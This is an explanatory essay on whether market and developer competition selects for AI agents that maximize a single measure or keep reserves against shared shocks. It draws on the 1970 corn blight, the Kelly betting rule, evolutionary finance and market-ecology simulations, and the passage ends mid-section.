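# Does competition among AI developers and AI agents favour lean maximizers or hedged systems?

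## The question and the record it comes from

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete for customers and investment. The systems also compete with each other when people use them as agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks such as buying, trading or writing software with little supervision. Over time, both kinds of competition change which systems are in use. They could favour systems that maximize one measure of success, or systems that give up some of that success to keep a reserve against surprises.

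In several industries, including corn seed and car parts, competition has rewarded producers who cut their reserves and settled on whatever was cheapest, until one shock hit all of them together. The worry is that AI will repeat this pattern, but it may differ from those industries in ways that prevent it.

### Lean maximizers and hedged heuristics

A lean maximizer pushes one measured objective as far as it can and keeps little or nothing in reserve. A hedged heuristic is a rule of behaviour that gives up some expected gain (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) to do tolerably across many conditions, including ones nobody foresaw.

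Suppose a factory needs 100,000 units of a part each year, and one supplier charges $10 per unit while another charges $10.40. A purchasing agent that minimises cost alone is a lean maximizer and buys everything from the cheaper supplier. An agent that always buys 30 percent of the parts from the more expensive one follows a hedged heuristic, which costs the factory an extra $12,000 a year. The factory gets no benefit from this in an ordinary year. But if a fire closes the cheaper supplier for a year, the factory still receives 30,000 parts instead of none. If each missing part means $20 of lost profit, splitting the order saves $600,000.

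With these invented figures, the rule saves more than it costs on average if the chance of such a stoppage is above 2 percent a year. At 3 percent, splitting the order saves an expected $18,000 a year and costs $12,000. Yet about 74 percent of ten-year periods (0.97^10) will have no stoppage, and the single-supplier agent will be ahead in the accounts in every year of those periods. At 1 percent, the rule costs more than it saves on average, but a factory might still keep it because it could not survive a year without parts or because it does not trust the 1 percent estimate.

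Lean maximizers and hedged systems are the ends of a range, and most real systems fall between them. Maximizing does not by itself make a system lean. An agent that maximized the factory's profit over twenty years, with a good estimate of the danger, would split the order at 3 percent without a rule requiring it. The single-supplier agent is lean because its measure is narrow and its owner judges it over a short period. Whether a reserve is worth holding even when it lowers the average gain is a mathematical question that depends on how gains compound and what kind of risk the agent faces. Independent risk strikes each agent separately, so some lose while others win, as when a fire closes a supplier that only one factory uses. Shared risk strikes all agents of a kind at once, as when the fire closes a supplier that a whole industry depends on.

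### What selection requires, and where it can act on AI

Selection is any process that keeps and copies some variants and drops others, whether or not anyone intends the result. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential survival), and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

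None of the three conditions depends on genes, so they apply to purchasing agents as well as to finches. If every agent on the market split its orders in the same way, competition could not favour one way of splitting them over another. If customers cancelled agents at random, the mix of agents would change in no consistent direction. If each new version bore no resemblance to the one before, the success of a cautious agent this year would not affect how cautious next year's agents were.

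Selection can act on AI systems at four points. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make behaviour that scored well more likely, and the next round starts from the adjusted parameters. Developers choose which trained candidates to release, and customers choose which agents to keep. Finally, selection can act on agents that manage their own funds, even if nobody compares them. A trading program that doubles its money can place larger trades the next year, while one that loses its money stops trading.

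People choose which AI systems to release and buy, and they write the score used in training. This resembles the breeding of crops and dogs (breeder selection) more than selection in the wild, and researchers dispute whether AI systems evolve by natural selection at all. A breeder can select for a trait that the environment has not yet tested. For example, a developer could simulate the fire at the supplier and prefer the agent that copes with it. Without such a test, having a second supplier improves none of the figures on which selection acts (the training score, the test result, the customer's bill, the agent's balance) unless a stoppage occurs during the measurement period.

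### Profit as the test of survival

Economists have long applied this kind of reasoning to firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian began with a problem in the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes. One action may have a higher average profit than another but also a wider range, so that it could bring larger profits or larger losses. Alchian wrote that it is nonsensical to ask which of them is the maximum. The factory choosing between one supplier and two faces this kind of choice.

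He proposed to look at firms' results and leave their motives aside. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led them there. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. After a while, the only travellers still moving are on that road. They chose it by luck, though an observer might call them wise, and if someone moved the petrol to another road, different travellers would get through. A firm also needs only to do better than its actual competitors, so a mediocre firm will last among worse ones.

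Long survival is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Someone who saw only those pairs might think they had a method. An AI trading agent's five good years could also be luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many agents started and how much each of them staked.

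Firms also copy one another. In Alchian's scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Managers who cannot calculate the best course adopt whatever the visibly successful firms have in common, and these habits become conventions. Sidney Winter, another economist, objected that the scheme did not explain how successful methods pass between firms, since rivals could hardly learn a method from a firm that did not know why it had succeeded. This objection is weaker for software, because a company can copy an agent exactly without understanding why it succeeded.

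Later economists drew a stronger conclusion from the argument than its author had. Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection* that Stephen Enke held that active competition would in the long run leave only firms that had come close to the optimum, by luck or skill, and that Milton Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. Blume and Easley conclude from later research that the selection argument holds in some economies but not in others.

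According to the original argument, competition leaves the firms that suit the conditions that have actually occurred, so it doesn't favour lean or hedged firms in general. Over many years without a fire, a firm with one supplier has lower costs than a firm with two. Rivals can see and copy its low costs, but the value of a second supplier isn't visible until it is needed.

### The corn blight of 1970

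American corn growing is the clearest example. Hybrid seed comes from crossing two inbred lines, and the producer has to stop one of them from shedding pollen. Crews used to do this by pulling off the tassels by hand. Plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a variant of the cell material outside the nucleus, produce no viable pollen, so they need no crews. Seed companies widely adopted the variant from the early 1960s to cut costs, and Marvin Bauer of Purdue University, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, puts its share of the corn grown in 1970 at 85 to 90 percent.

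The cytoplasm also made the plants highly susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. Between late winter and the end of August 1970, the blight spread from Florida to Minnesota and Ontario. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or close to 15 percent, short of a forecast of 4.8 billion, though Bauer notes that drought caused part of the shortfall. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15 percent of the crop and $1.0 billion at the time.

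Pollen sterility and susceptibility were correlated traits, meaning that selecting for one also changed the other. According to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), a single gene produced both. The crop also looked varied. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes the plant pathologist Art Hooker, who warned in the spring of 1970 that the many inbred lines gave the hybrids genetic variety but their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform".

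Opinions differ on how far the industry was to blame. Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, said in MPR's radio programme *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known of the susceptibility. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) likewise calls the epidemic an unlucky result of a gain in efficiency and rejects the textbook view that it was a grievous error. That is fair to the breeders of the early 1960s, but there was a warning by 1968. Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist, recalls in the University of Wisconsin Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) that he planted inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm and found that another disease, yellow leaf blight, attacked only the Texas ones. The trade's chief distributor of inbred seed answered "Young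 man, do you know what you are saying?" when Worf advised seed producers to return to normal cytoplasm on vulnerable sites.

On either account the incentives were the same. A seed company that kept detasseling by hand paid every year for protection its customers had no reason to value, since farmers generally do not worry about vulnerability until it affects production, as the National Research Council observes. Recovery was quick. Growers planted more resistant seed in 1971 than anyone had expected, but Bauer credits the recovery mostly to a cool, dry summer. One epidemic cannot show how often cheap uniformity causes no harm, and people remember this one because the damage was so large.

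Just-in-time supply chains involve the same trade-off. Manufacturers hold almost no stock and rely on parts arriving as they need them, which lowers costs in ordinary years but stops production early when a shared supplier fails.

### What may be different about AI

Four features of AI make it unsafe to assume that the lesson of the corn fields applies to it. One is that anyone who holds an AI agent's files can copy it exactly, as often as the available computers allow. Copying might make a family of agents robust, because some copies will survive a loss that ruins others, or it might mainly spread whichever agent looked best last quarter.

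Developers also replace AI models within months, whereas a seed line or a firm may last for decades. Can competition favour a reserve that helps only once in thirty years if no version of a model stays in use for three years?

Many agents also run on the same base model, a large trained model on which developers build many different products. Is the base model a common component beneath the apparent variety of these products, as the Texas cytoplasm was in the hybrids? If so, a factory that buys from two suppliers could still lose both on the same day because the agents running them made the same mistake.

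The blight destroyed about a sixth of one corn crop, but seed with normal cytoplasm still existed, and the growers who survived the loss could plant it the next spring. Will the first large shock to AI systems be small and slow enough to leave time to replace the systems that fail?

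## Theory: when growth favours staking everything and when it favours a reserve

A purchasing agent's savings add up from year to year, but a trading agent's money multiplies. The number of copies of an agent also multiplies if each success leads people to make more copies.

### Two kinds of average

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) compares a population that either doubles or quadruples each generation, with equal chances, to one that always triples. Both have the same arithmetic mean growth, since half the sum of 2 and 4 is 3. But after one doubling and one quadrupling, the first population is 8 times its original size, while the second is 9 times its own. The right average for things that multiply is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For 2 and 4 it is about 2.83, so the first population grows more slowly. If both start at the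 same size, the steady population is more than three times as large as the other after twenty generations with ten doublings and ten quadruplings.

Variation therefore slows growth even when the arithmetic mean stays the same. In the extreme case, a single generation with no offspring makes the whole product zero, however large the other numbers are.

### The Kelly rule

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) asked how much a gambler should bet after receiving advance but unreliable news of the results. Suppose the news lets the gambler win with probability 0.75. A win doubles the stake and a loss takes all of it, so each dollar staked gains 50 cents on average. A gambler who wants the highest average wealth will therefore stake everything in every round, which multiplies their money by 1.5 a round on average (0.75 × 2).

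The all-in gambler who starts with $1,000 has a 5.6 percent chance (0.75^10) of winning all ten bets and ending with $1,024,000. Any loss leaves the gambler with nothing. The average over these outcomes is about $57,700, but no all-in gambler ends with that amount.

Kelly looked at the rate of growth instead. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of the capital each time, W wins and L losses multiply the capital by (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L. Over many rounds three quarters of the bets win, so the logarithm of the growth per round approaches

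0.75 × log(1 + f) + 0.25 × log(1 − f).

This is highest where 0.75/(1 + f) equals 0.25/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.5. The same steps give f = 2q − 1 for any even-money bet that wins with probability q. This fraction, called the growth-optimal stake, is the share of its resources an agent should risk to grow fastest in the long run. The Kelly rule is to stake that share every time.

A gambler who follows the rule here multiplies the capital by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. The arithmetic mean is 1.25 a round, well below the all-in gambler's 1.5. But three wins and one loss, in any order, multiply the capital by 1.6875, which is growth of about 14 percent a round. Other stakes do worse, as the formula shows:

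| Share of capital staked | Average gain per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 45.0% | −9.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% | ruin at the first loss |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake, but long-run growth peaks at a stake of one half and turns negative above about 84 percent. Overestimating the chance of winning is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it. If the true chance is 75 percent, a gambler who thinks it is 95 percent will stake 90 percent of their money each round, and their money will shrink towards nothing. A gambler who thinks it is 62.5 percent will stake 25 percent, and their money will still grow by 10 percent a round.

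According to Kelly, a gambler who bets the growth-optimal fraction in a game that never ends will, with probability one, "get ahead and stay ahead" of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction. If the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke. Kelly's result also requires that the gambler can reinvest his winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and does not let him bet his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return, and he will almost surely get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

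An AI agent whose owner withdraws the profits every week is in the same position as this husband. If the owner keeps the agents with the largest total profits, the all-in agent wins. A trading agent that reinvests its gains is in the position of Kelly's first gambler, and staking everything on each bet ends in ruin.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected in 1971 that the highest geometric mean is the right goal only for investors who value each doubling of wealth as much as the last. Brennan and Lo accept this for investors but find the geometric mean far more compelling in population biology. Samuelson's objection is about what a person should want, but selection depends on how many of each type remain, so the geometric mean can predict which type will survive even if no member of that type cares about growth.

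### When each agent makes its own bet

Kelly's gamblers bet on the same events, so two gamblers with the same strategy win and lose together. The result changes if each agent's bet is independent. Suppose a million all-in agents start with one dollar each. After the first round, about 750,000 of them hold two dollars and the rest hold nothing, for a total of about $1.5 million. A million agents that stake half their money hold about $1.25 million. The all-in group now holds the average of $1.50 per agent, whereas a single all-in gambler would have either two dollars or nothing. The ratio of the all-in group's wealth to the other group's grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, so after ten rounds the all-in group is about six times as rich.

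This lead lasts only if the winners spread their money over new bets. If each winner kept staking all its money on a single bet, a quarter of those remaining would fail each round, and after 48 rounds about one of the million would be left.

Copying prevents this if each winner's two dollars pay for two agents with one dollar each, each of which then bets independently. A family that starts with a single all-in agent has a one in three chance of dying out, usually early. (The chance s solves s = 0.25 + 0.75s², because the family dies out if the first agent loses its bet, or if it wins and both copies' families die out.) For a family that starts with ten agents, the chance is about 1 in 59,000. A large family grows by close to 50 percent a round, and holding money back only slows its growth.

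Robson (1996), in *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility*, concluded that the attitude to risk favoured by selection depends on whether individuals face independent risks or a shared one. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, restate his argument. Each individual draws a number of offspring from a lottery and then dies. If the draws are independent, a large population grows by the arithmetic mean of the lottery, so selection favours whatever produces the most offspring on average, regardless of risk. If everyone receives the same draw, the population grows at the expected logarithm of the number of offspring, which corresponds to the geometric mean. Selection then favours individuals that avoid the risk unless it raises the average number of offspring enough to compensate. Heller and Nehama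 (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, credit the contrast between the two means to a 1969 paper by Lewontin and Cohen.

The penalty on shared risk depends partly on what the risky choice is compared with, a point Robson and Samuelson take from work by Robatto and Szentes. A population that doubles in some years and quadruples in others is at a disadvantage against one that triples every year. But the same growth can be described as a continuous rate, about 69 percent in one year and 139 percent in another, and a population that always grew at the average of those rates would multiply by 2.83 a year. The variable population loses nothing compared with that one. The penalty returns when there is a delay between birth and reproduction, because shared swings in adult fertility then slow growth even when they are measured as rates. The all-in gambler's loss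 is a penalty under either description, since no finite rate of decline takes a population to zero in one round.

*Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (Wu and Pulcu, 2026) reports simulations in which 1,000 randomly generated strategies competed in each of 10,000 environments. Strategies that overvalued large rewards relative to their probability tended to win, which Wu and Pulcu attribute to their tracking the difference in value between two options more precisely. The model calculates a group's fitness as the sum of its members' outcomes, estimated from expected values, so no single bad draw can wipe out a group. The result therefore applies to independent bets and is not evidence that all-in strategies survive a shared shock.

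### Why varied behaviour survives a shared shock

A population can also protect itself by having its members do different things. In Brennan and Lo (2012), *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, animals choose between nesting in a valley and nesting on a plateau. Three generations in four are sunny. In a sunny generation, each valley nest produces three offspring and each plateau nest produces none, and in a rainy generation the numbers are reversed. Always nesting in the valley gives an individual the most offspring on average.

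The simulation started with five types of ten members each, which differed only in how often they chose the valley. By generation 13, the type that always chose it had grown to 15.9 million members, while the type that chose it 75 percent of the time had 31,149. It rained in the next generation, and the type that always chose the valley fell to zero. By generation 25, the 75 percent type had 174 million members. It had nearly died out early, with only six members left in generation 2, so the right strategy does not guarantee that a small population will survive. A type that chose the valley 90 percent of the time also survived the rain and reached 7.2 million.

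This population hedges in the same way as the Kelly gambler. At even odds, a gambler who puts 75 percent of the capital on a win and 25 percent on a loss ends each round with 1.5 or 0.5 times the capital, the same result as betting half on a win and keeping the other half in reserve. The plateau nests are the population's reserve. They are wasted in a sunny generation, and averaging success over thirteen sunny generations would make them look like a mistake.

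Brennan and Lo find that variety loses its advantage when the weather is independent for each individual. In every generation some valleys flood but most do not, so the population grows fastest if every member makes the choice that is best for itself.

Variety is especially useful when an individual cannot hold a reserve of its own. Heller and Nehama describe a choice between a safe option that gives exactly one offspring and a risky option that gives everyone who takes it either four offspring or a quarter of one on average, with equal chances. A population whose members all choose alike does not grow in the long run, whichever option they take. If half of them take each option, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good generations and by 0.625 in bad ones, so in the long run it grows by 25 percent a generation. The members can achieve this without dividing their individual choices, as long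 as they differ in how much risk they accept.

### A rare shock among many separate bets

Most agents face a mixture of the two risks. The following example applies the formulas above to invented figures to show how much reserve such an agent needs.

Suppose that large families of copied agents make the separate bets described earlier, so that each dollar staked gains an average of e = 0.5 dollars a round (e is just a label here, not the mathematical constant). In addition, there is a probability of c = 1 percent each round that a shared shock destroys every stake in every bet, while money held back is safe. A family that stakes a fraction f of its money then multiplies it by 1 + ef in an ordinary round and by 1 − f in a round with a shock. Its long-run growth is the average logarithm of these factors:

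(1 − c) × log(1 + ef) + c × log(1 − f).

Growth is fastest where (1 − c) × e/(1 + ef) equals c/(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = 1 − c(1 + 1/e).

With these figures f is 0.97, so the best reserve is 3 percent. Kelly derived a general formula for how much money gamblers should hold back when the racetrack takes a share of each bet. It also gives 3 percent for a bet that returns 1.5 times the stake with a probability of 99 percent.

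The all-in family dies at the first shock, which has an even chance of arriving by about round 69. After 69 rounds without a shock, that family has about 290,000 times as much money as a family that stakes half, but only twice as much as one that stakes 97 percent. If the shock comes then, the 97 percent family loses almost everything but recovers in about nine ordinary rounds. Right after the shock, it is still about 8,700 times as rich as the family that stakes half.

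In this example, long-run selection therefore removes the family with no reserve, but it also leaves the heavily hedged family far behind. A very small reserve is almost as good as the best one, because a family that keeps one recovers so quickly. A family that holds back only 0.1 percent grows by about 39 percent a round in the long run, compared with 43 percent for a family with the best stake.

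Much of this comes from the assumed gain of 50 percent a round, which few businesses could earn. If the average gain is 5 percent, the formula gives a reserve of 21 percent, and if it is 2 percent, a reserve of 51 percent. Lower gains also make it less tempting to hold no reserve. At a gain of 2 percent a round, the family that stakes everything is only about twice as rich after 69 rounds as one that stakes half. A lean strategy therefore builds its largest lead before a shock in very profitable activities, where the best strategy is also nearly lean.

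The formula applies when selection runs long enough to include shocks. If developers compare agents over 20 rounds and then replace them, there is an 82 percent chance that no shock occurs during the comparison. In that case, the all-in family finishes 38 times as rich as the one that staked half. A developer who copied the winner would have chosen the only type that cannot survive a shock, and the results would contain no evidence of the mistake.

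### Do Kelly bettors come to dominate?

In *Dreamtime Finance*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the Kelly rule is close to the strategy that would win an evolutionary competition among investors. In its investment form, the rule divides money among assets in proportion to their expected share of future payouts. Someone who expects land to make up 30 percent of the world's wealth in the distant future puts 30 percent of their money into land, whatever its price today. Hanson predicts that funds following such rules will eventually dominate financial prices unless the world coordinates to stop them. He thinks a century of large markets has been far too short for this to happen, and that it depends mainly on whether funds can and will reinvest most of their gains. The theorem he relies on concerns markets in which investors' strategies affect prices, an effect that the simple bets here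 leave out.

People who accept the same mathematics have disagreed online about whether this is right, partly because they disagree about what to count. In the bet that everyone wins or loses together, the all-in gambler's average wealth across all possible histories is about 83 million times the Kelly gambler's after 100 rounds. But all of that wealth lies in the single history in which every bet wins, which has a probability of about one in three trillion. In every other history, the all-in gambler is broke. The Kelly gambler's median wealth is about 480,000 times the starting sum.

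A person could reasonably care about the average over all possible histories, for example because they want the greatest total number of descendants across all of them. No calculation can show that preference to be wrong. But the average is a poor predictor of which AI systems will last, because they compete in only one history, and in nearly all histories the gamblers who still have money are those who kept a reserve.

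The disagreement also depends on whether the gamblers' bets are independent. If they are, the average over gamblers is money the group actually holds in a single history, and a large enough group of all-in gamblers will hold most of the wealth for any given number of rounds. But if the group's size is fixed and its members never share their winnings, they will almost certainly all lose everything eventually. With the bet used here, making the group ten times larger delays this by only about eight rounds.

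Defenders of the Kelly rule can answer that gamblers with separate bets should exchange shares in them. Each would then own a small slice of every bet, and the combined result would hardly vary. The two types would then bet almost alike. The growth-optimal stake for a single bet is one half, but for a pool of many independent bets it is close to everything, because the pool gains about 50 percent in nearly every round. With shared shocks, as in the earlier illustration, it is 97 percent. The Kelly rule therefore prescribes different degrees of caution for different agents, and a family of copies can follow it while each copy stakes everything it has.

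### How copying changes the risk

Copying an agent spreads independent risk over many cases, but it can also turn independent risk into shared risk. Suppose a company sells the single-supplier purchasing agent to 1,000 factories, and each supplier has a 1 percent chance of closing for a year. The second supplier then costs a factory $12,000 a year and saves it an expected $6,000.

If every factory has its own supplier, the factories together are about $6 million a year better off than if they had split their orders, although about ten of them stop in a typical year. If they all buy from the same supplier, they save $12 million in an ordinary year, but in the year it closes they end up $588 million worse off than with split orders. The average gain is $6 million a year in both cases. But an industry that can absorb ten stoppages a year may not survive 1,000 at once, and customers who drop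 the agent afterwards will all do so at the same time.

Agents can share a risk without intending to. A thousand copies of an agent that always picks the cheapest offer will tend to pick the same one if they search the same market. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) finds that individuals with highly correlated risks appear to form groups even when each acts independently. By the same reasoning, selection would act on the thousand copies almost as if they were one large agent making one large bet. Different products built on the same base model could also form such a group, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

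An agent cannot tell from its own results whether other copies lose in the same rounds as it does or in different ones. A copy that wins three bets in four has the same record either way. *To maximize or randomize?*, an experiment on financial decisions in which each player's risk was independent, points out that people also do not necessarily distinguish shared risk from independent risk in daily life, even if evolution shaped their preferences for one of them.

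Someone who can see all the copies can compare their losses and make the copies differ where they would otherwise fail together. For instance, the company could have its agents choose at random among the three cheapest suppliers. This would cost each factory a little but keep most of them running after a fire at one supplier. Extra money held by every copy would help less if the model itself failed, because the agents meant to spend it on replacement parts would all be out of action.

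## Theory: what markets select for through prices and bankruptcy

The gamblers in the previous examples bet at fixed odds. In a market, traders set the odds for one another, because an asset that many of them want becomes expensive and earns each buyer less. A strategy's success therefore depends on which other strategies traders use and how much money they invest in each.

### The Kelly rule in a market

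Suppose traders can buy two kinds of claim. One pays a dollar at the end of the period if a shared shock occurs, and the other pays a dollar if it does not. The true chance of a shock is 1 percent. A trader who follows the Kelly rule puts 1 percent of their money into shock claims and 99 percent into the other kind, whatever the claims cost.

Everyone pays the same prices, so prices cancel out when one trader's wealth is divided by another's. Only the way they split their money matters. The table compares other traders with the Kelly trader, assuming that all of them reinvest everything:

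| Share of money in shock claims | Relative wealth after a period without a shock | Relative wealth after a shock | Long-run change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.0% | zero | ruin at the first shock |
| 0.1% | +0.9% | −90% | −1.4% |
| 10% | −9.1% | ten times as much | −6.9% |

All three eventually lose their market share to the Kelly trader. Of the two who buy some protection, the one who buys ten times too much loses share faster than the one who buys ten times too little. The one who buys too little also looks better for a long time. There is an even chance of going 69 periods without a shock, and by then this trader's wealth has grown 87 percent relative to the Kelly trader's.

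In *Evolution and market behavior*, Blume and Easley (1992) proved that if one trader's rule makes that trader's share of total wealth grow faster than any other rule in the market would, the trader ends up with all the wealth, and prices become what they would be if nobody else were trading. Among traders who save the same fraction of their wealth, the Kelly rule has this property.

A trader's saving rate matters as much to its survival as its bets do. Suppose the Kelly trader spends 5 percent of its wealth each period and the trader with 0.1 percent in shock claims spends only 3 percent. The underinsured trader loses nine tenths of its relative wealth in every shock, but in the long run it still gains about 0.7 percent a period relative to the Kelly trader and takes over the market.

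*Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules* (Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé) extends the analysis to assets that pay dividends for many periods. Investors keep fixed proportions of their money in each asset, cannot borrow, and all spend the same fraction of their wealth. The investment form of the Kelly rule, which here divides money according to the assets' expected dividends, is the only strategy that drives out all the others from any starting point. *Evolutionary Finance* (Chen, 2024) reviews models in which assets last one period and rivals may adapt their strategies to everything that has happened so far. In these models, the Kelly rule still guarantees its user a lasting share of the wealth, whatever the rivals do.

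### When traders choose how much to save

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) seems to contradict this. In its model, survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, so a timid trader and a bold one who are equally patient and have equally accurate beliefs have the same prospects of survival.

The model assumes complete markets, meaning that traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome. It also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and that each trader plans both spending and investment to maximize expected utility. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index for the case where the chances are the same every period:

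log β − Σ p × log(p/q).

β is the trader's discount factor, which is closer to 1 the more the trader values future consumption. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, p is an outcome's true probability, and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct. It is about 0.014 for a trader who thinks the chance of a shock is 0.1 percent when it is 1 percent, which corresponds to the 1.4 percent loss in the table. Any trader whose index is below another trader's vanishes from the market.

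Attitude to risk doesn't determine which traders survive in the long run, because traders with different beliefs exchange claims on outcomes they think unlikely for claims on outcomes they think likely. Over time, the trader who estimates the chances best ends up with most of the claims that pay. A risk-averse trader with wrong beliefs makes smaller bets, so its share of wealth shrinks more slowly, but it still shrinks.

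The two results differ over a trader whose beliefs are correct but who hedges more than the Kelly rule requires. Its investments grow more slowly, so it falls behind and disappears if it must save the same fraction as everyone else, but it can keep up if it is free to spend less. In both models, a trader does worse if it misestimates the shock.

The 2006 conclusion also fails if the economy grows fast enough, because traders who are more willing to postpone consumption can then take over despite a lower index. This result depends on a term in the utility function that economists usually interpret as attitude to risk. Blume and Easley consider that interpretation misleading here, because the same thing would happen in an economy without uncertainty.

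Incomplete markets can reverse the result. In an example from the 2008 survey, two traders start with equal wealth and buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One expects this, while the other wrongly expects the money to triple and therefore saves more. No asset lets the accurate trader bet against the mistake. After ten periods, the accurate trader has 1.7 percent of their combined wealth.

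### Which assumptions fit AI agents

An AI trading agent consumes nothing, and its owner decides how much profit to withdraw, usually by a rule unrelated to how cautious the agent is. Models with a fixed saving rate therefore describe such agents better than models in which agents choose how much to save. An agent that hedges more than growth requires cannot make up for the lost growth by spending less. A company that owns both the agent and its funds could leave more money with a cautious agent, but would do so only if it already wanted caution.

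The assumption that markets are complete is also unrealistic. A factory cannot buy a claim that pays out whenever its purchasing agent makes the same mistake as every other agent on the same base model. Without such claims, an agent that underestimates this danger may outgrow a more accurate one because its optimistic forecasts persuade its owner to reinvest more. According to Blume and Easley, however, the economist Alvaro Sandroni found that even incomplete markets favour traders who combine correct beliefs with the preferences behind the Kelly rule.

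If every agent underestimates the probability of a shock, selection can at best produce a market dominated by the least wrong agent.

### Crowded strategies and slow selection

These theorems describe what happens eventually. *How market ecology explains market malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2021) examines how long it might take by simulating a market with one stock and one bond, in which three strategies compete. Value investors estimate what the stock is worth from its dividends and buy when the price is below their estimate. Trend followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. Noise traders buy and sell largely at random, with a slight tendency to buy when the stock is cheap.

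The researchers first held each strategy's wealth constant within each run and varied it between runs. Value investors and trend followers earned lower average returns as more money followed their own strategy. Biologists call such an effect density dependence. Near the point where all three strategies earn the same, trend followers' returns were more than twenty times as sensitive to the amount of money in their own strategy as noise traders' returns were.

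At that point, noise traders hold about 43 percent of the wealth, value investors 34 percent and trend followers 23 percent. Each earns 2.05 percent a year, almost the same as the 2 percent from holding the stock. If one strategy's share of the wealth rises above this level, its return falls and the other two earn more. Competition in this market therefore tends to preserve a mixture of strategies, whereas in the Kelly theorems one rule ends up with all the wealth.

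Reserves can also benefit from density dependence, because a reserve may become more valuable as fewer firms hold one. If nearly every factory relies on the same supplier and a fire shuts it down, the few with a second supplier can charge high prices for their products. But they gain from this only if they stay in business until the fire.

When the researchers let the three strategies reinvest their returns, wealth moved towards the balanced mixture on average, but individual runs were often more than 20 percent away from it after 200 simulated years. Large changes in the strategies' shares of wealth took more than a century. Prices swung most when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich.

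Luck explains the slowness. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the volatility of that return. Scholl and colleagues estimate the number of years needed to confirm that one strategy is better than another as

(s/ΔS)²,

where ΔS is the difference between their yearly Sharpe ratios and s is the number of standard deviations required as proof. Holding a broad index of American shares has a ratio of about 0.5. Confirming that another strategy achieves 0.6, with two standard deviations of confidence, takes (2/0.1)² = 400 years. To confirm an advantage in one year, the difference would have to be 2.

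Moving money to the winners more quickly does not solve this. The market settled at roughly the same pace as the strength of reinvestment ranged from a tenth of its normal value to three times normal. How randomly noise traders behaved had a much larger effect. Rapidly copying AI agents would presumably have the same limit, since it would multiply lucky agents as well as skilled ones.

This is a toy model with three fixed strategies, and AI agents often produce evidence much faster. A purchasing agent that places thousands of separate orders a day will reveal an ordinary weakness within days. But a shock that hits all its copies together provides only one observation, however many copies there are. A reserve's regular costs are also much easier to measure than its rare benefits. Selection can therefore remove a useful reserve quickly, yet be too weak to remove a dangerous strategy before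 the market changes or a new version replaces the agent.

### Agents that stop when their money runs out

Bankruptcy removes a strategy whether or not there is statistical proof that it performs worse, but it does not favour firms that maximize expected profit. Blume and Easley describe a model by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm's owners maximize the expected value of their dividends, counting later dividends for less. The owners' best policy is to withdraw any retained earnings above a certain level. Because the firm's reserve never exceeds that level, a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it, and such a run is almost certain to come eventually. Firms that keep more of their earnings have a chance of surviving forever.

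The possibility of bankruptcy also changes how an agent behaves beforehand. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget b and a fixed number of rounds. In each round the agent chooses an action whose possible gains and losses it knows. The result changes its budget, and if a loss uses up the budget, the agent stops and earns nothing more. Its only goal is the highest expected total reward. The value of an action is

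E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) × V(b′),

where R is the reward in this round, P(b′) is the chance of having a budget of b′ afterwards, and V(b′) is the value of continuing with that budget. The sum covers only budgets above zero.

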